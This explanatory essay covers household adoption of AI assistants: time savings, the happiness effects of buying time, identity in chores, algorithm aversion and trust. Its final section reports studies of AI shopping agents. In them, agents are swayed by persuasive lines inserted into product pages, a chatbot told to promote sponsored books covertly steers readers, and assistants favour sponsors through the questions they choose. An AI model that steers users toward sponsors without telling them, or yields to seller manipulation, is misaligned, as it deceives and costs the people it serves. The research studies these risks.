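A study of real behaviour suggests that AI can save this much time, at least on chores done on a screen. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) used Americans' home browsing records from 2021 to 2024 to see what changed when a household took up ChatGPT. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that the records covered more than 200,000 households, and that generative AI made people 76% to 176% more efficient at "productive" online tasks, such as job hunting, planning travel and buying detergent. At those rates, an hour's work would take 22 to 34 minutes. Halving a 47-minute shop is an efficiency gain of about 100%,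 which is within that range.

Blank and colleagues estimated the efficiency gain from shifts in browsing time, using a model based on Becker's, rather than by timing chores, so the figure depends on the model's assumptions. Households that took up ChatGPT did more leisure browsing, while their time on productive tasks stayed the same. If chores got faster but still took as long in total, people must have done more of them or done them more thoroughly. Someone who used to look at three washing machines may now compare ten, which is a benefit but doesn't give them more free time.

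The economist Diane Coyle was more pessimistic in Project Syndicate in 2024, arguing that digital technology has so far produced nothing that saves households as much work as the washing machine did. Instead it has let companies pass work to their customers, who now scan their own groceries and file their own taxes. The time-use figures suggest one reason. Laundry was long, physical and unpleasant, and the machine did most of it, while AI assistants mostly help with the smaller part of housework that involves choosing and planning.

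The survey misses some of that planning because, except for childcare, it records only a person's main activity. Someone who plans the week's dinners while driving home is counted only as travelling. The 10 minutes a day it reports for household management is probably too low, and an assistant might be able to take over the planning it leaves out.

People who do more housework can be less willing to hand it over. Americans aged 65 and over spend 2.7 hours a day on household activities, compared with 43 minutes for those aged 15 to 19, but in the international Ipsos survey older people were much more likely to refuse automatic buying. Becker's model can explain this, since a retired person gives up no pay by going to the shop. Among adults living with children, those with a job spend 1.7 hours a day on household activities and those without one spend 3.1 hours. The employed adults probably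 gain more from each minute saved, but they have less housework to save time on.

### What happens when people pay to save time

People have long paid others to do their chores, so there is evidence on whether buying time makes them better off. The best-known study, *Buying time promotes happiness* by Ashley Whillans, Elizabeth Dunn and three colleagues (2017), surveyed more than 6,000 people in North America and Europe. Those who paid for time-saving services were more satisfied with life, whether they were rich or poor. But that may be because satisfied people are more inclined to hire a cleaner, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

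Researchers gave 60 working adults in Vancouver $40 (Canadian) on each of two consecutive weekends. On one weekend, participants had to spend the money on something that would save them time. Some paid for cleaning and others had groceries delivered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Want to be happier?* (2017). On the other weekend, participants bought themselves something material.

People were in a better mood at the end of the day when they had spent money to save time. Their positive mood scores averaged 4.00, compared with 3.71 after a material purchase, according to *UX Happiness Insights*. In *Exchanging cents for seconds*, Whillans concluded from the same experiment that this was partly because they felt less pressed for time.

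Because each person spent money both ways, personality and income can't explain the difference. But the experiment had only 60 participants and measured their mood on the day. The $40 was also a gift, so the result shows that time was a better use of free money than a shirt or a book, but not that anyone would have been happier paying for the time themselves.

Later research has been less encouraging. *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* (Whillans and West, 2022) reports a much larger trial with 1,070 working mothers in Kibera, a poor district of Nairobi. For three weeks, some received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, which the researchers expected to save three to seven hours a week. Others received the same value in cash, and the rest received nothing. The women given vouchers reported doing less unpaid work. But by the end, wellbeing, stress and conflict at home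 had improved by similar amounts in all three groups. For wellbeing, the data were 41 times more likely if the groups didn't differ than if they did.

Kibera differs from Vancouver in most relevant ways. Working women in Kibera earn one or two dollars a day, so cash is worth a great deal to them. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether a Canadian office worker should hire a cleaner, but it does show that saving people several hours a week doesn't reliably make them happier.

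The benefit of buying time looks small among Americans. In *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, Lok and Dunn (2022) used a survey of 15,545 people who had applied for a loan from a financial company. The 47% who paid to save time in a typical month were happier than the others by a tenth of a standard deviation, half the gap between people who gave to charity and people who didn't. The difference held after controlling for age, gender and income, but it was not statistically significant within any single income bracket. Oddly, buying time was linked to greater happiness only among people who said they cared more about money than time.

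*How spending decisions shape happiness in everyday life* (Stenlund, Guo and colleagues) reports on 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 to spend within three months. They rated how happy each purchase made them, and time-saving purchases brought more happiness in richer countries than in poorer ones. That may explain part of the difference between Vancouver and Kibera. But the evidence is limited, because people chose their own purchases and only 71 of the 3,225 were meant to save time.

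Buying time probably helps people in rich countries a little. Most of the services in these studies were physical, such as cleaning and cooking. A grocery assistant that saves a net 16 minutes of choosing is a much smaller purchase, so it may not improve people's mood as much.

### Why people who can afford help go without

Many people who can afford to buy time don't, which casts some doubt on how good a buy it is. In the 2017 research, just under half of 818 millionaires spent nothing on having others do tasks they disliked. UBC Psychology's *Using money to buy time linked to increased happiness* reports that when the researchers asked 98 working adults how they would spend an unexpected $40, only 2% chose something that would save time. Among the people who received $10,000, 71 of 3,225 purchases saved time, which is also about 2%.

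Whillans thinks people undervalue time because it is abstract. Money has an obvious use, but picturing what to do with a free afternoon takes some thought. In an interview with Nautilus, Whillans said that people choosing between cash and a voucher that would save them two hours don't see the voucher as helpful until someone reminds them what else they could do with that time. On this view, people would want more help than they now buy if they considered how they would use the time it saved.

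The Billfold's *We're Happier if We Pay Someone Else to Do Our Chores* (2017), a sceptical response to the study, gives a simpler explanation. Forty dollars buys perhaps two hours of cleaning, and the customer has to find a cleaner, check that they are trustworthy, explain the job and stay while they do it. This is the effort of checking again. It explains the 2% well, but the millionaires less well, because they could keep the same cleaner for years and spread that effort over hundreds of visits.

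Guilt also stops some people from paying for help. In *Service Provider Salience*, Whillans, Lee-Yoon and Dunn found in an experiment with 350 people that participants felt guiltier, and were less willing to pay for a chore, when they were more aware of the person who would do it. In a further study with 390 people, emphasising how the work benefited that person reduced the effect. An AI assistant removes much of this guilt because no person has to do the chore, though someone still packs and delivers the groceries. Some households that would never hire help might therefore use software. A different discomfort would remain, because people in North America take pride in being busy and, as Whillans says in Harvard Magazine's *Cashing Out For Happiness*, like to pretend that they can do it all.

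People also think it is fairer for a company to ask them to spend time to save money, as Lyft does with its cheaper "Wait & Save" rides, than to spend money to save time, as Uber does with "Priority Pickup". Trupia and Shaddy (2025) found this in *No Time to Buy*, across six experiments with 3,631 participants. Charging a monthly fee for an assistant that does the shopping means asking people to spend money to save time. The same assistant might seem fairer if it came free with something else or paid for itself through lower prices, which fits the New Zealanders' interest in discounts.

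If people forget what an hour is worth, companies could create demand for AI assistants by reminding them. If the trouble of arranging help puts people off, reminders won't do much, and the assistant has to work with less explanation. The second explanation seems more important for groceries, where the saving is a matter of minutes and most people already know what they would do with them. The small gap in happiness that Lok and Dunn found also suggests that, on average, people who never buy time aren't missing much, although a survey can't settle that.

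### Small chores and dreaded ones

An assistant saves very little time on tasks that are already quick. If reordering detergent by hand takes three minutes a month, that time is worth 75 cents at $15 an hour, and a minute of checking the assistant's order reduces the gain to 50 cents. If the assistant once orders the wrong kind and the return takes 20 minutes, the mistake costs $5, or ten months of gains. Doing such a task often doesn't help much unless the checking becomes rarer, because someone who reviews every order spends that minute every time. Choosing a song takes even less time, so whether to hand it over depends almost entirely on enjoyment.

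Handing over a task gains more when the task is long and unpleasant. An hour spent on the phone disputing a rise in the internet bill is worth $15, and someone who dreads the call might pay another $10 to avoid it, because the lost enjoyment is negative. After subtracting $2.50 for ten minutes of checking and $2 for possible errors, the gain is $20.50, before counting any money off the bill. Handing over grocery shopping would take ten weeks to gain as much.

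Dreaded tasks come up rarely, however, and companies charge for assistants by the month. Handing over two such calls a year and a weekly grocery shop would be worth about $145 to the household in the basic example, while ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, handing over the groceries alone would be worth $312 a year. People who already subscribe to ChatGPT for work or Amazon Prime for deliveries pay nothing extra, and their largest remaining burden is the eight minutes of checking.

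## Tasks people like doing or see as part of themselves

In the grocery example, the lost enjoyment of shopping was worth $1 a week. For some tasks, the enjoyment is worth far more than the time an AI assistant could save. Someone might spend an hour baking a loaf with $1.50 of ingredients when the bakery sells a similar one for $4. If their time is worth $15 an hour, the home-made loaf costs $16.50, so baking it must be worth at least $12.50 to them in some other way.

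People may want to bake their own bread however well a machine could do it. They may simply enjoy baking. They may see it as part of who they are, so that a loaf from a machine would be no achievement. Or the loaf may be for a neighbour who has just come home from hospital, and the time spent baking it is part of the gift.

Cooking can involve all three on one day and none on the next. In the family with the vegetarian daughter, the father might spend the afternoon of her birthday making mushroom risotto. He enjoys cooking it, he is proud of the result, and she knows he made it for her. On a Tuesday he heats up soup because three people need to eat by seven. If a pollster asks whether he would let an AI handle dinner, his answer may depend on which day he has in mind.

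### How pleasant the chores are

*Measuring Social Well Being (SWB) in Real Time* (Robinson and Tracy, 2015) compared three national surveys in which Americans rated their daily activities. In 1975, about 2,000 people rated how much they enjoyed 22 activities in general, from 0 (dislike a great deal) to 10 (enjoy a great deal). In 1985, 2,538 people used the same scale to rate everything they had done the previous day. Between 2010 and 2013, the American Time Use Survey asked about 36,000 people how happy, sad, stressed, tired and in pain they had felt during three randomly chosen activities from the day before. Robinson and Tracy combined those answers into one score that rises with happiness and falls with the other four feelings.

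| Activity | 1975, in general (0–10) | 1985, the day before (0–10) | 2010–13, combined score (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6.2 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Grocery shopping | 4.6 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Cleaning and housework | 4.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Laundry | not rated | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Paying bills | not rated | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Watching television | 5.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Paid work | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |

The columns use different methods, so only the order within each one means much. Among the chores, cooking ranks first and grocery shopping second in all three. Paying bills scored lowest of all in 2010–13, partly because stress lowers the newer score. None of the surveys included ratings of planning meals or keeping track of what the house needs, and paying bills is the most similar task on the list.

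People seem to dislike chores less than is commonly assumed. Most chores scored near or above the middle of the enjoyment scale in 1985, and in a 2015 survey of British people in paid work, men enjoyed housework more than their jobs on average (British Sociological Association, *Men enjoy their jobs less than they do housework on average*). In 2010–13, Americans felt slightly worse watching television than shopping for groceries. Television's score is lower because people often watch when they are already tired, but the average shopper would apparently gain little pleasure by watching television instead.

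Averages also hide a lot of disagreement. FlowingData's *Mixed Feelings of Happiness and Meaning* charts the full range of answers in the American Time Use Survey, which are mixed for housework and "all over the place" for managing money. The average rating for cooking would probably be lower if everyone had to cook. The people who rated it in 1985 and 2010–13 had all cooked the day before, and people who hate cooking presumably do less of it.

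### Taking credit for the result

Automating a task can take away credit for the result as well as enjoyment. Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni (2018), in *Man Versus Machine*, argue that people who see an activity as part of their identity want to credit the result to their own skill, and that automation makes this harder. They tested this in six studies.

In one of them, the researchers found 150 Americans who had chosen and bought a new car and knew how to drive a manual. Some months earlier, these drivers had rated their agreement with statements such as "I am really into driving" on a seven-point scale. Each extra point raised the odds of owning a manual car by about a third, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for driving skill and for beliefs about which gearbox works better.

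The other studies were experiments. In one, 338 Dutch students spent five minutes writing about either Dutch flowers or what their country's cycling culture meant to them. They then imagined buying a bicycle that came with an optional free battery to help with pedalling. Of those who had written about flowers, 78% chose the battery, compared with 66% of those who had written about cycling.

In the experiment closest to household tasks, 402 business students each saw one of three advertisements. One was for ordinary pans and knives, and another was for a machine that does all the cooking at the touch of a button. The third described the same machine as a tool that lets cooks recreate family favourites and set the time and temperature themselves. The more cooking mattered to the students, the more they liked the pans and the less they liked the push-button machine. Their liking for the machine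 that left the cook in control hardly changed with how much they cared about cooking.

Even students only slightly above average on the seven-point cooking scale preferred the pans to the push-button machine. The preference held for scores above 3.69, and the average was 3.61. Students who scored below 2.40 preferred the machine.

An AI assistant that suggests three ways to use up some mushrooms seems closer to the machine that leaves the cook in control, and the cook can still take credit for dinner. That would help explain why advice is so much more popular than delegation, although Leung and colleagues tested kitchen equipment rather than software.

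Leung and colleagues also claim that credit matters independently of enjoyment, but their evidence for this is less solid. They asked 305 people to imagine a fishing trip, and told half of them to think of fishing as an important part of who they were. Of that half, 45% chose a rod that hooks the fish automatically, compared with 61% of the others, even though people generally expected the automatic rod to catch more fish. Wanting credit for the catch accounted for a statistically significant part of the gap, and expected enjoyment didn't. But the estimate for enjoyment was slightly larger than the one for credit (−0.32 against −0.30), and missed significance only because it was less precise, with a range from −0.72 to 0.02. The experiment supports the role of credit but doesn't rule out enjoyment.

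### Valuing what one has made

People also tend to overvalue things they have made themselves. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) asked some students to assemble a plain black IKEA storage box and others to inspect one already built. All 52 then bid real money for the box. Anyone who bid at least a randomly drawn price had to buy the box at that price, so nobody had a reason to bid more or less than it was worth to them. The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents.

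In a second experiment, people folded paper frogs and cranes and bid 23 cents for their own work. Other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces and 27 cents for some that experts had made. Students bid $1.46 for an IKEA box they had finished assembling, but only 59 cents if they had to stop two steps before the end. People also bid twice as much for a Lego set they had built as for their partner's, but the difference was smaller and no longer significant when the sets were taken apart again.

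Later research has mostly confirmed the IKEA effect but suggests it is smaller than it first appeared. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) replicated it and attributed it to a feeling of ownership. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, combined 45 studies and estimated the average difference at 0.57 standard deviations. Studies that find weak effects seem to go unpublished more often, and correcting for that reduced the estimate to 0.38. At that size, about 65 out of 100 people who made something would value it more than the average person who didn't, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

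People's fondness for things they make is a weaker reason to refuse an AI assistant than it first appears. The experiments measured what participants thought of an object after making it, and they hadn't chosen whether to make it. Someone may be fond of the dinners they cook and still be glad to order a takeaway. An assistant that plans the meal and buys the ingredients also leaves all the cooking to the person.

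Norton's team and Leung's both mention the instant cake mixes of the 1950s, which sold poorly until manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg. The story fits the theory, but both teams admit other possible reasons for the improved sales, such as better taste.

An assistant's plan could feel like people's own if they help make it. Pelled found an effect of 0.63 for digital products that people customised and 0.29 for those they made without customising. The second effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Still, changing two of an assistant's five dinner suggestions may be enough to make people feel the week's plan is their own.

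### Tasks that seem to need human judgement

People sometimes keep a task because they doubt that a machine understands it. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, found that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which depend on measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. Among household tasks, comparing the running costs of two washing machines is objective, while choosing a present for an aunt is subjective.

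In one experiment, Castelo and colleagues ran online advertisements for advice from either an algorithm or a human. For financial advice, people were about equally likely to click on either advertisement. For dating advice, they clicked on the human adviser's at least three times as often as on the algorithm's. This is useful evidence because it records what people did when they didn't know they were being studied, although clicking didn't commit them to anything. The researchers' two field studies had more than 56,000 participants in total.

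People's reluctance to use AI for these tasks depends partly on how companies describe the task. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports that an advertisement for a dating algorithm drew more clicks when it presented numbers as the best way to choose whom to date. People also relied more on an algorithm for a subjective task after reading that algorithms could compose music and recognise emotions.

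Better assistants should overcome doubts about AI's ability, but not reluctance that comes from enjoyment, identity or care. The experiments took place before ChatGPT existed, so those doubts may already have weakened. Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted almost as much automation for creative work as for their jobs, but much less for mental health, where they may both doubt AI's ability and want human company.

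### Effort as a sign of care

When a task is for someone else, that person's opinion matters too. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, ran six studies with 3,935 British participants on how people see those who use AI for tasks such as writing wedding vows, speeches and personal messages. They concluded that AI can't replace the effort people put into their relationships. In an experiment with 208 people, reported in The Decoder's *Don't use ChatGPT to message friends if you want healthy relationships*, participants thought that a friend who used AI to write to them had made less effort, and they felt less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of where they stood.

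In both cases the participants knew about the AI, but in everyday life recipients often don't. In Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, the researchers describe an experiment in which people judged the sender more harshly when they learned that AI had written a message. When nobody told them, they assumed that a person had written it. Even people who used AI at least every other day assumed this, though they were slightly less harsh when they did know. Developments Today's *A revealing contradiction in how people judge AI-generated communication* suggests that using the tools may not be enough to change how people judge messages from others.

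People who write their own birthday messages only to avoid seeming lazy have little to fear from using an assistant without telling anyone, but people who write them as a way of thinking about a friend still have a reason to keep writing them, whether or not the friend could tell.

In the PYMNTS survey, almost as many consumers were interested in an AI agent that buys gifts as in one for groceries and meals, even though buying presents might seem like a task people would especially want to keep for themselves. Many people probably care about giving a good present but dislike looking for one. They may still want to choose from the agent's suggestions.

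Caring for others also changes how a chore feels. The Institute for Family Studies' *Life With Kids Is Better* reports that Americans are more likely to give household activities, including chores and cooking, the highest rating for meaning when their children are with them. In *Cooking for others is food for the soul*, Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 231 students and 295 other adults in Hong Kong how they felt at different moments in their daily lives. People reported being happier and in a better mood when cooking for someone else, and introverts benefited most.

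But people who cooked for others more often weren't reliably happier in general. In a separate survey of 520 people, they reported more positive feelings but also more negative ones. Cooking for others can be both a pleasure and an obligation. The moment-by-moment reports can't establish cause and effect either, since people may choose to cook for someone when they are already in a good mood.

### Do people hand over the dull parts?

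Friedman (2026) argues in *No, People Don't Want More AI In Their Life* that people want AI to do boring tasks so they have more time for what they love. If people refuse help with tasks because they enjoy them, we would expect them to make the same choice within a single activity, handing over the dull steps and keeping the pleasant ones.

An experiment by Leung and colleagues comes close to testing this. About 400 Americans imagined making bread, half of them as keen amateur bakers, and rated whether they would borrow a neighbour's machine from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely). The keen bakers were less willing than the others to borrow a machine that bakes the whole loaf, averaging 0.12 against 1.52, but about as willing to borrow one that only kneads the dough, averaging 1.08 against 1.25.

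The researchers chose the two machines based on how much skill they replace, not how enjoyable the work is. A separate group rated baking bread as needing more skill than mixing dough (5.06 versus 4.44 out of 7). Kneading is repetitive, but some bakers love it. The experiment therefore shows only that people who identify with a task will give up the steps that take little skill, though these are often dull too.

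In another experiment, 200 people imagined being keen cyclists who were buying a new bicycle. A free battery was accepted by 80% for riding to work but only 57% for weekend rides. Leung and colleagues conclude that identity explains the difference, because they think pedalling is about equally enjoyable in both cases. That assumption seems doubtful, since ten miles in city traffic are less fun than a ten-mile weekend ride, so either enjoyment or identity could explain the result. Either way, a person's willingness to automate an activity can depend on the occasion.

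The idea explains less well which household tasks people refuse to hand over. It fits Accenture's finding that people are most willing to let agents handle recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts, which resemble the bills that Americans rated so badly. But Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted to automate personal finance no more than household tasks, and that worry about losing fulfilment was only weakly linked to their answers. Enjoyment, identity and care also don't explain why so many people in the Ipsos survey refused AI help with a shopping list.

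The experiments probably exaggerate how much identity matters in everyday life. Several asked people to pretend to be keen bakers, cyclists or anglers, and Leung and colleagues warn that such answers may reflect people's theories about behaviour rather than how they behave. The Dutch students had just written about cycling when they turned down the battery, but people don't usually write about what a household task means to them before deciding whether to use an app for it.

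Many people who identified with an activity still accepted automation. Nearly half of the participants who imagined being anglers chose the automatic rod, and those who imagined being bakers were, on average, indifferent to the bread machine. Of the 150 car buyers, all of whom could drive a manual, 77% owned an automatic, although many new cars in the United States aren't available with a manual gearbox.

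Most household tasks are also routine far more often than they are special. The father with the risotto cooks one birthday dinner a year for his daughter and dozens of ordinary weeknight dinners. He could refuse all help with the birthday dinner and still gladly let an assistant plan many of the others, provided he trusted it to get them right.

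## Control, mistakes and whose interests the assistant serves

The father might let an assistant plan his weeknight dinners if he trusted it, but people who say they don't trust an AI assistant can mean at least four things. They may expect it to make mistakes, dislike losing the final say even if it does the job well, suspect that it favours a shop or the company that runs it, or fear for their data and money. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, trust was the best predictor of how much automation people wanted, but a low trust score doesn't show which of these worries a person has.

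### One bottle of detergent

If the family asks an assistant to reorder unscented detergent because scented kinds give the daughter a rash, any of the four worries could come true without the others.

The assistant might order the scented version, and the mother might approve it without noticing because the two bottles look almost the same. This could happen even if the price was fair and the payment was safe.

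It might instead order the right bottle at the lowest price. She can't fault the purchase, but she is annoyed that the assistant didn't ask her first.

Or it might ask her to approve a $14 bottle of detergent without mentioning an equally good one for $11, because the maker of the more expensive bottle pays the assistant's company a commission. She makes the decision and the detergent works, but she has unknowingly overpaid by $3.

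Finally, the order might go perfectly, and a month later a thief uses the card number that the shop had stored.

Better software would order the right bottle but leave the commission in place, and safer payments wouldn't give the mother back her decision.

### Losing faith after a mistake

People seem to forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in five studies with about 2,400 participants (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015). In one study, 361 people read the applications of real business students and predicted how well each had done. A statistical model made predictions for the same students. Some participants first practised on 15 students and saw how close they came, some saw the model's 15 predictions, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's, earning $1 for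 each of ten predictions within five percentile points of the truth.

The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and nearly twice as large when they ranked American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model work were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, but the 741 as a whole were among the least likely to choose it. In the study of 361 people, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among those who hadn't seen it work and 2.6 among those who had. Watching humans make larger errors didn't consistently lower confidence in humans.

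A weekly grocery order would give people many chances to lose faith in this way. An assistant that gets 39 of 40 items right still makes a visible mistake every week, whereas a parent who forgets the milk rarely decides to stop doing the shopping.

### A small say can be enough

The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). For a bonus, as before, 288 people predicted how 20 school pupils had ranked in a maths test. They knew that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to accept all the model's predictions or none, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to ten points, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule ten of the 20, 73% did.

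How much control people had hardly mattered, as long as they had some. In a further study with 816 people, 47% of those offered a model they couldn't change chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust its predictions by up to ten points, 71% for five points and 68% for two. People who could move a prediction by two points moved it by only 1.3 on average. That can't correct much of a 17.5-point error, so their accuracy improved mainly because more of them used the model.

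If this carries over to shopping, being able to swap two items in a basket of 40 might reassure people nearly as much as being able to change the whole basket. The result is a little worrying, since a company could win people over with a control that protects them from almost nothing. But small corrections to a basket are probably worth more than small corrections to a forecast of test scores, because a shopper often knows something the assistant doesn't, such as that there is half a bag of rice in the cupboard.

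Later research suggests that people's general reluctance to use AI is weaker than these experiments might imply. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent studies and smaller in more realistic ones. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which used 287 results, also found a small and shrinking reluctance. MIT Sloan reports that another review, of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal touch. Reordering detergent fits those conditions better than planning the daughter's dinners.

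These averages are consistent with the finding about mistakes. In the 2015 studies, people who hadn't watched the model work also had more confidence in it than in human forecasters, and confidence fell only when people saw it err. Li and colleagues also cite research in which people held AI to higher standards of trust when they saw it as an agent rather than a tool. People may therefore judge an assistant that buys the wrong thing more harshly than one that only suggests it.

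### Does the assistant work for its user?

In March 2026, the advertising company Horizon Media surveyed 1,000 American consumers who already use AI. According to Chain Store Age's *Survey: Some skepticism remains among AI shopping agent users*, 76% believed AI shopping agents should work for them, but only 27% believed they do. "Work for them" could mean taking the customer's side or simply working well, so part of the gap may reflect doubts about quality. Still, 90% were satisfied with AI-assisted shopping, so the doubt hasn't put people off advice. But only 33% were comfortable letting AI complete a purchase, compared with 70% for hunting for deals.

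A shopping assistant could fail its user because a seller influences it or because the company that runs it wants to sell something, and researchers have tested both possibilities.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, asked 17 AI models to open two product pages in an online shop and put the better one in the basket. The researchers altered the pages before they reached the model, for instance by adding a line calling one product a best seller. They ran more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made 50 choices each from the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for people and for three of the models.

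| Feature of the product | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried a persuasive line | 9.9 | 37.2 | 13.4 | 0.5 |
| Had the higher rating | 5.0 | 46.7 | 61.8 | 2.9 |
| Was cheaper | 9.4 | 32.5 | 24.5 | −0.9 |
| Came first | 4.0 | −9.2 | 16.7 | 88.8 |

The results for persuasive lines only partly support Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are much more easily swayed than people. In the trials that people also took, nine of the 17 models responded to the lines less than people did, mostly because ratings and prices determined the choice. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, the lines shifted the choices of 14 models by roughly 10 to 60 points, but no people took that version.

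Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because the models had no information about what the user wanted and a higher rating is some evidence of quality. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred whichever page came first almost every time, which is harder to defend. When the researchers told models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of those recommendations nearly disappeared.

Newer models have similar weaknesses. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents, running on six models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to a simulated grocery shop. Each agent bought six items for a meal with friends, choosing between two products for each. Without steering, agents picked the target product about half the time. They kept it 92% of the time when the shop had preselected it, and picked it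 96% of the time when the shop described it as having the highest customer satisfaction. Setting the models to reason at length first lowered the first figure to 86% but raised the second to 98%.

A shop that can steer an AI agent can also charge more. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines, added a sales line to one and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. With six of the lines, the models chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A 2% rise in the bill would cancel the gain from handing over the weekly grocery shop, and most of that range is above 2%. However, the models tested are mostly old, and a real shopper would often tell the assistant what they want.

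The company behind the assistant may be a bigger problem than the shops. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers secretly chose a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. Labelling the books "Sponsored" and warning people in advance reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the books were not labelled, fewer than one in four people who talked to this chatbot noticed any bias.

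The chatbot's promotion mattered far more than the order of the books. Only 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book when the chatbot listed those books first but described them neutrally. Participants also seem to have liked their choices. They could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. Most of those who kept their book still did so after learning about the sponsorship. The harm was probably small, since a reader may enjoy either of two novels. It would be larger for a family that ends up with a more expensive detergent every month.

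A company could steer people without recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) shows in a simulation how an assistant can favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. If the sponsor's detergent is good at removing stains, the assistant asks about stains and never about price. Users can partly protect themselves if they know to add a short instruction to their request. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), doing so cut sponsored recommendations to zero in every OpenAI model tested and by a factor of 47 in open-source models.

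An assistant can also work against its user by being helpful. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one AI agent shop for headphones from another in 720 conversations. Half of the shopping agents received a description of the customer, such as a graduate student or an audiophile, but no budget. The others received a maximum budget of $50 to $500 and instructions to keep it secret. A third agent then read each conversation and guessed the most the customer would pay.

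When the agents had a description of the customer, the guesses rose by about $100 for every $100 more that the customer would pay. When they had a secret budget, the guesses rose by only $21. The agents with a description revealed how much the customer would pay through their questions, since someone who asks whether better noise cancelling is worth $40 more is probably short of money. Deleting every mention of the customer's job and lifestyle from the conversations made almost no difference.

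Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part in this experiment, and the seller was instructed to answer honestly and not to push expensive products. So the study shows that a seller could learn what a customer would pay, but the seller didn't overcharge anyone. That information is of little use to a shop selling detergent at a fixed shelf price. It would matter more for hotel rooms, or in any shop that sets a separate price for each customer.

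These experiments show that companies could steer their users without most of them noticing, so the suspicion is reasonable, but none of them shows how often companies do this.

### Fraud, money and blame

Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports a survey of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. Three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent that completes a purchase and pays by itself, even within spending limits they had set. The four main concerns were losing control, errors and who is liable for them, distrust of how agents decide, and the security of personal data.

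Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to shops, surveyed 2,000 people in the United States and Britain, as Russell reports in *Survey: Majority of consumers don't trust AI to make purchases for them*. More than half thought AI could increase online fraud, and 46.5% would not trust any company to manage purchases for them. These fears may not determine what people do, since Wheeler and colleagues found no separate link between privacy concerns and how much automation people wanted.

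PYMNTS asked people who were open to generative AI whose buying agent they would trust most. Just over a quarter chose their digital wallet, nearly a fifth their card issuer and 16% the shops they use. PYMNTS's interpretation is that people trust they could supervise and reverse a purchase, because banks and card companies have long handled refunds. That seems plausible, but the answers also depend on which options a survey offers. In Riskified's survey, 31.2% preferred general AI tools such as ChatGPT for AI shopping and 27% preferred retailers' own sites or apps. People can't always use the provider they trust most, because Amazon stops outside agents from buying in its store.

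People most often hold the AI platform responsible when a purchase goes wrong. Riskified asked who should be responsible for an unauthorised or mistaken purchase, and 50.8% said the AI platform, 23.2% the retailer or brand, and 18.7% themselves. Forrester also found that consumers expect the AI platform to take responsibility, but few are confident that anyone will protect them.

Their doubts are understandable, because existing protections deal with theft better than with mistakes. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, and cardholders can dispute charges for goods that never arrive. These rules don't fit well when the assistant orders a scented detergent by mistake, because the family gave it permission to buy and the shop delivered what the assistant ordered. Unless the card company or the assistant's maker promises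 more, the family depends on the shop's returns policy. Shoppers in the European Union and Britain can cancel most online orders, but not fresh food, within 14 days for any reason.

### What approval costs

An approval step restores the final say, but it works less well against the other worries. The mother can spot a wrong brand or a strange price, but she may miss a scented bottle that looks like the unscented one, and she can't see the cheaper detergent that the assistant left out. The readers in the e-book experiment made the final choice themselves, and most of those whose chatbot promoted sponsored books still picked one. A face or fingerprint check before payment helps against thieves, but it doesn't stop a shop from keeping a record of what the family buys.

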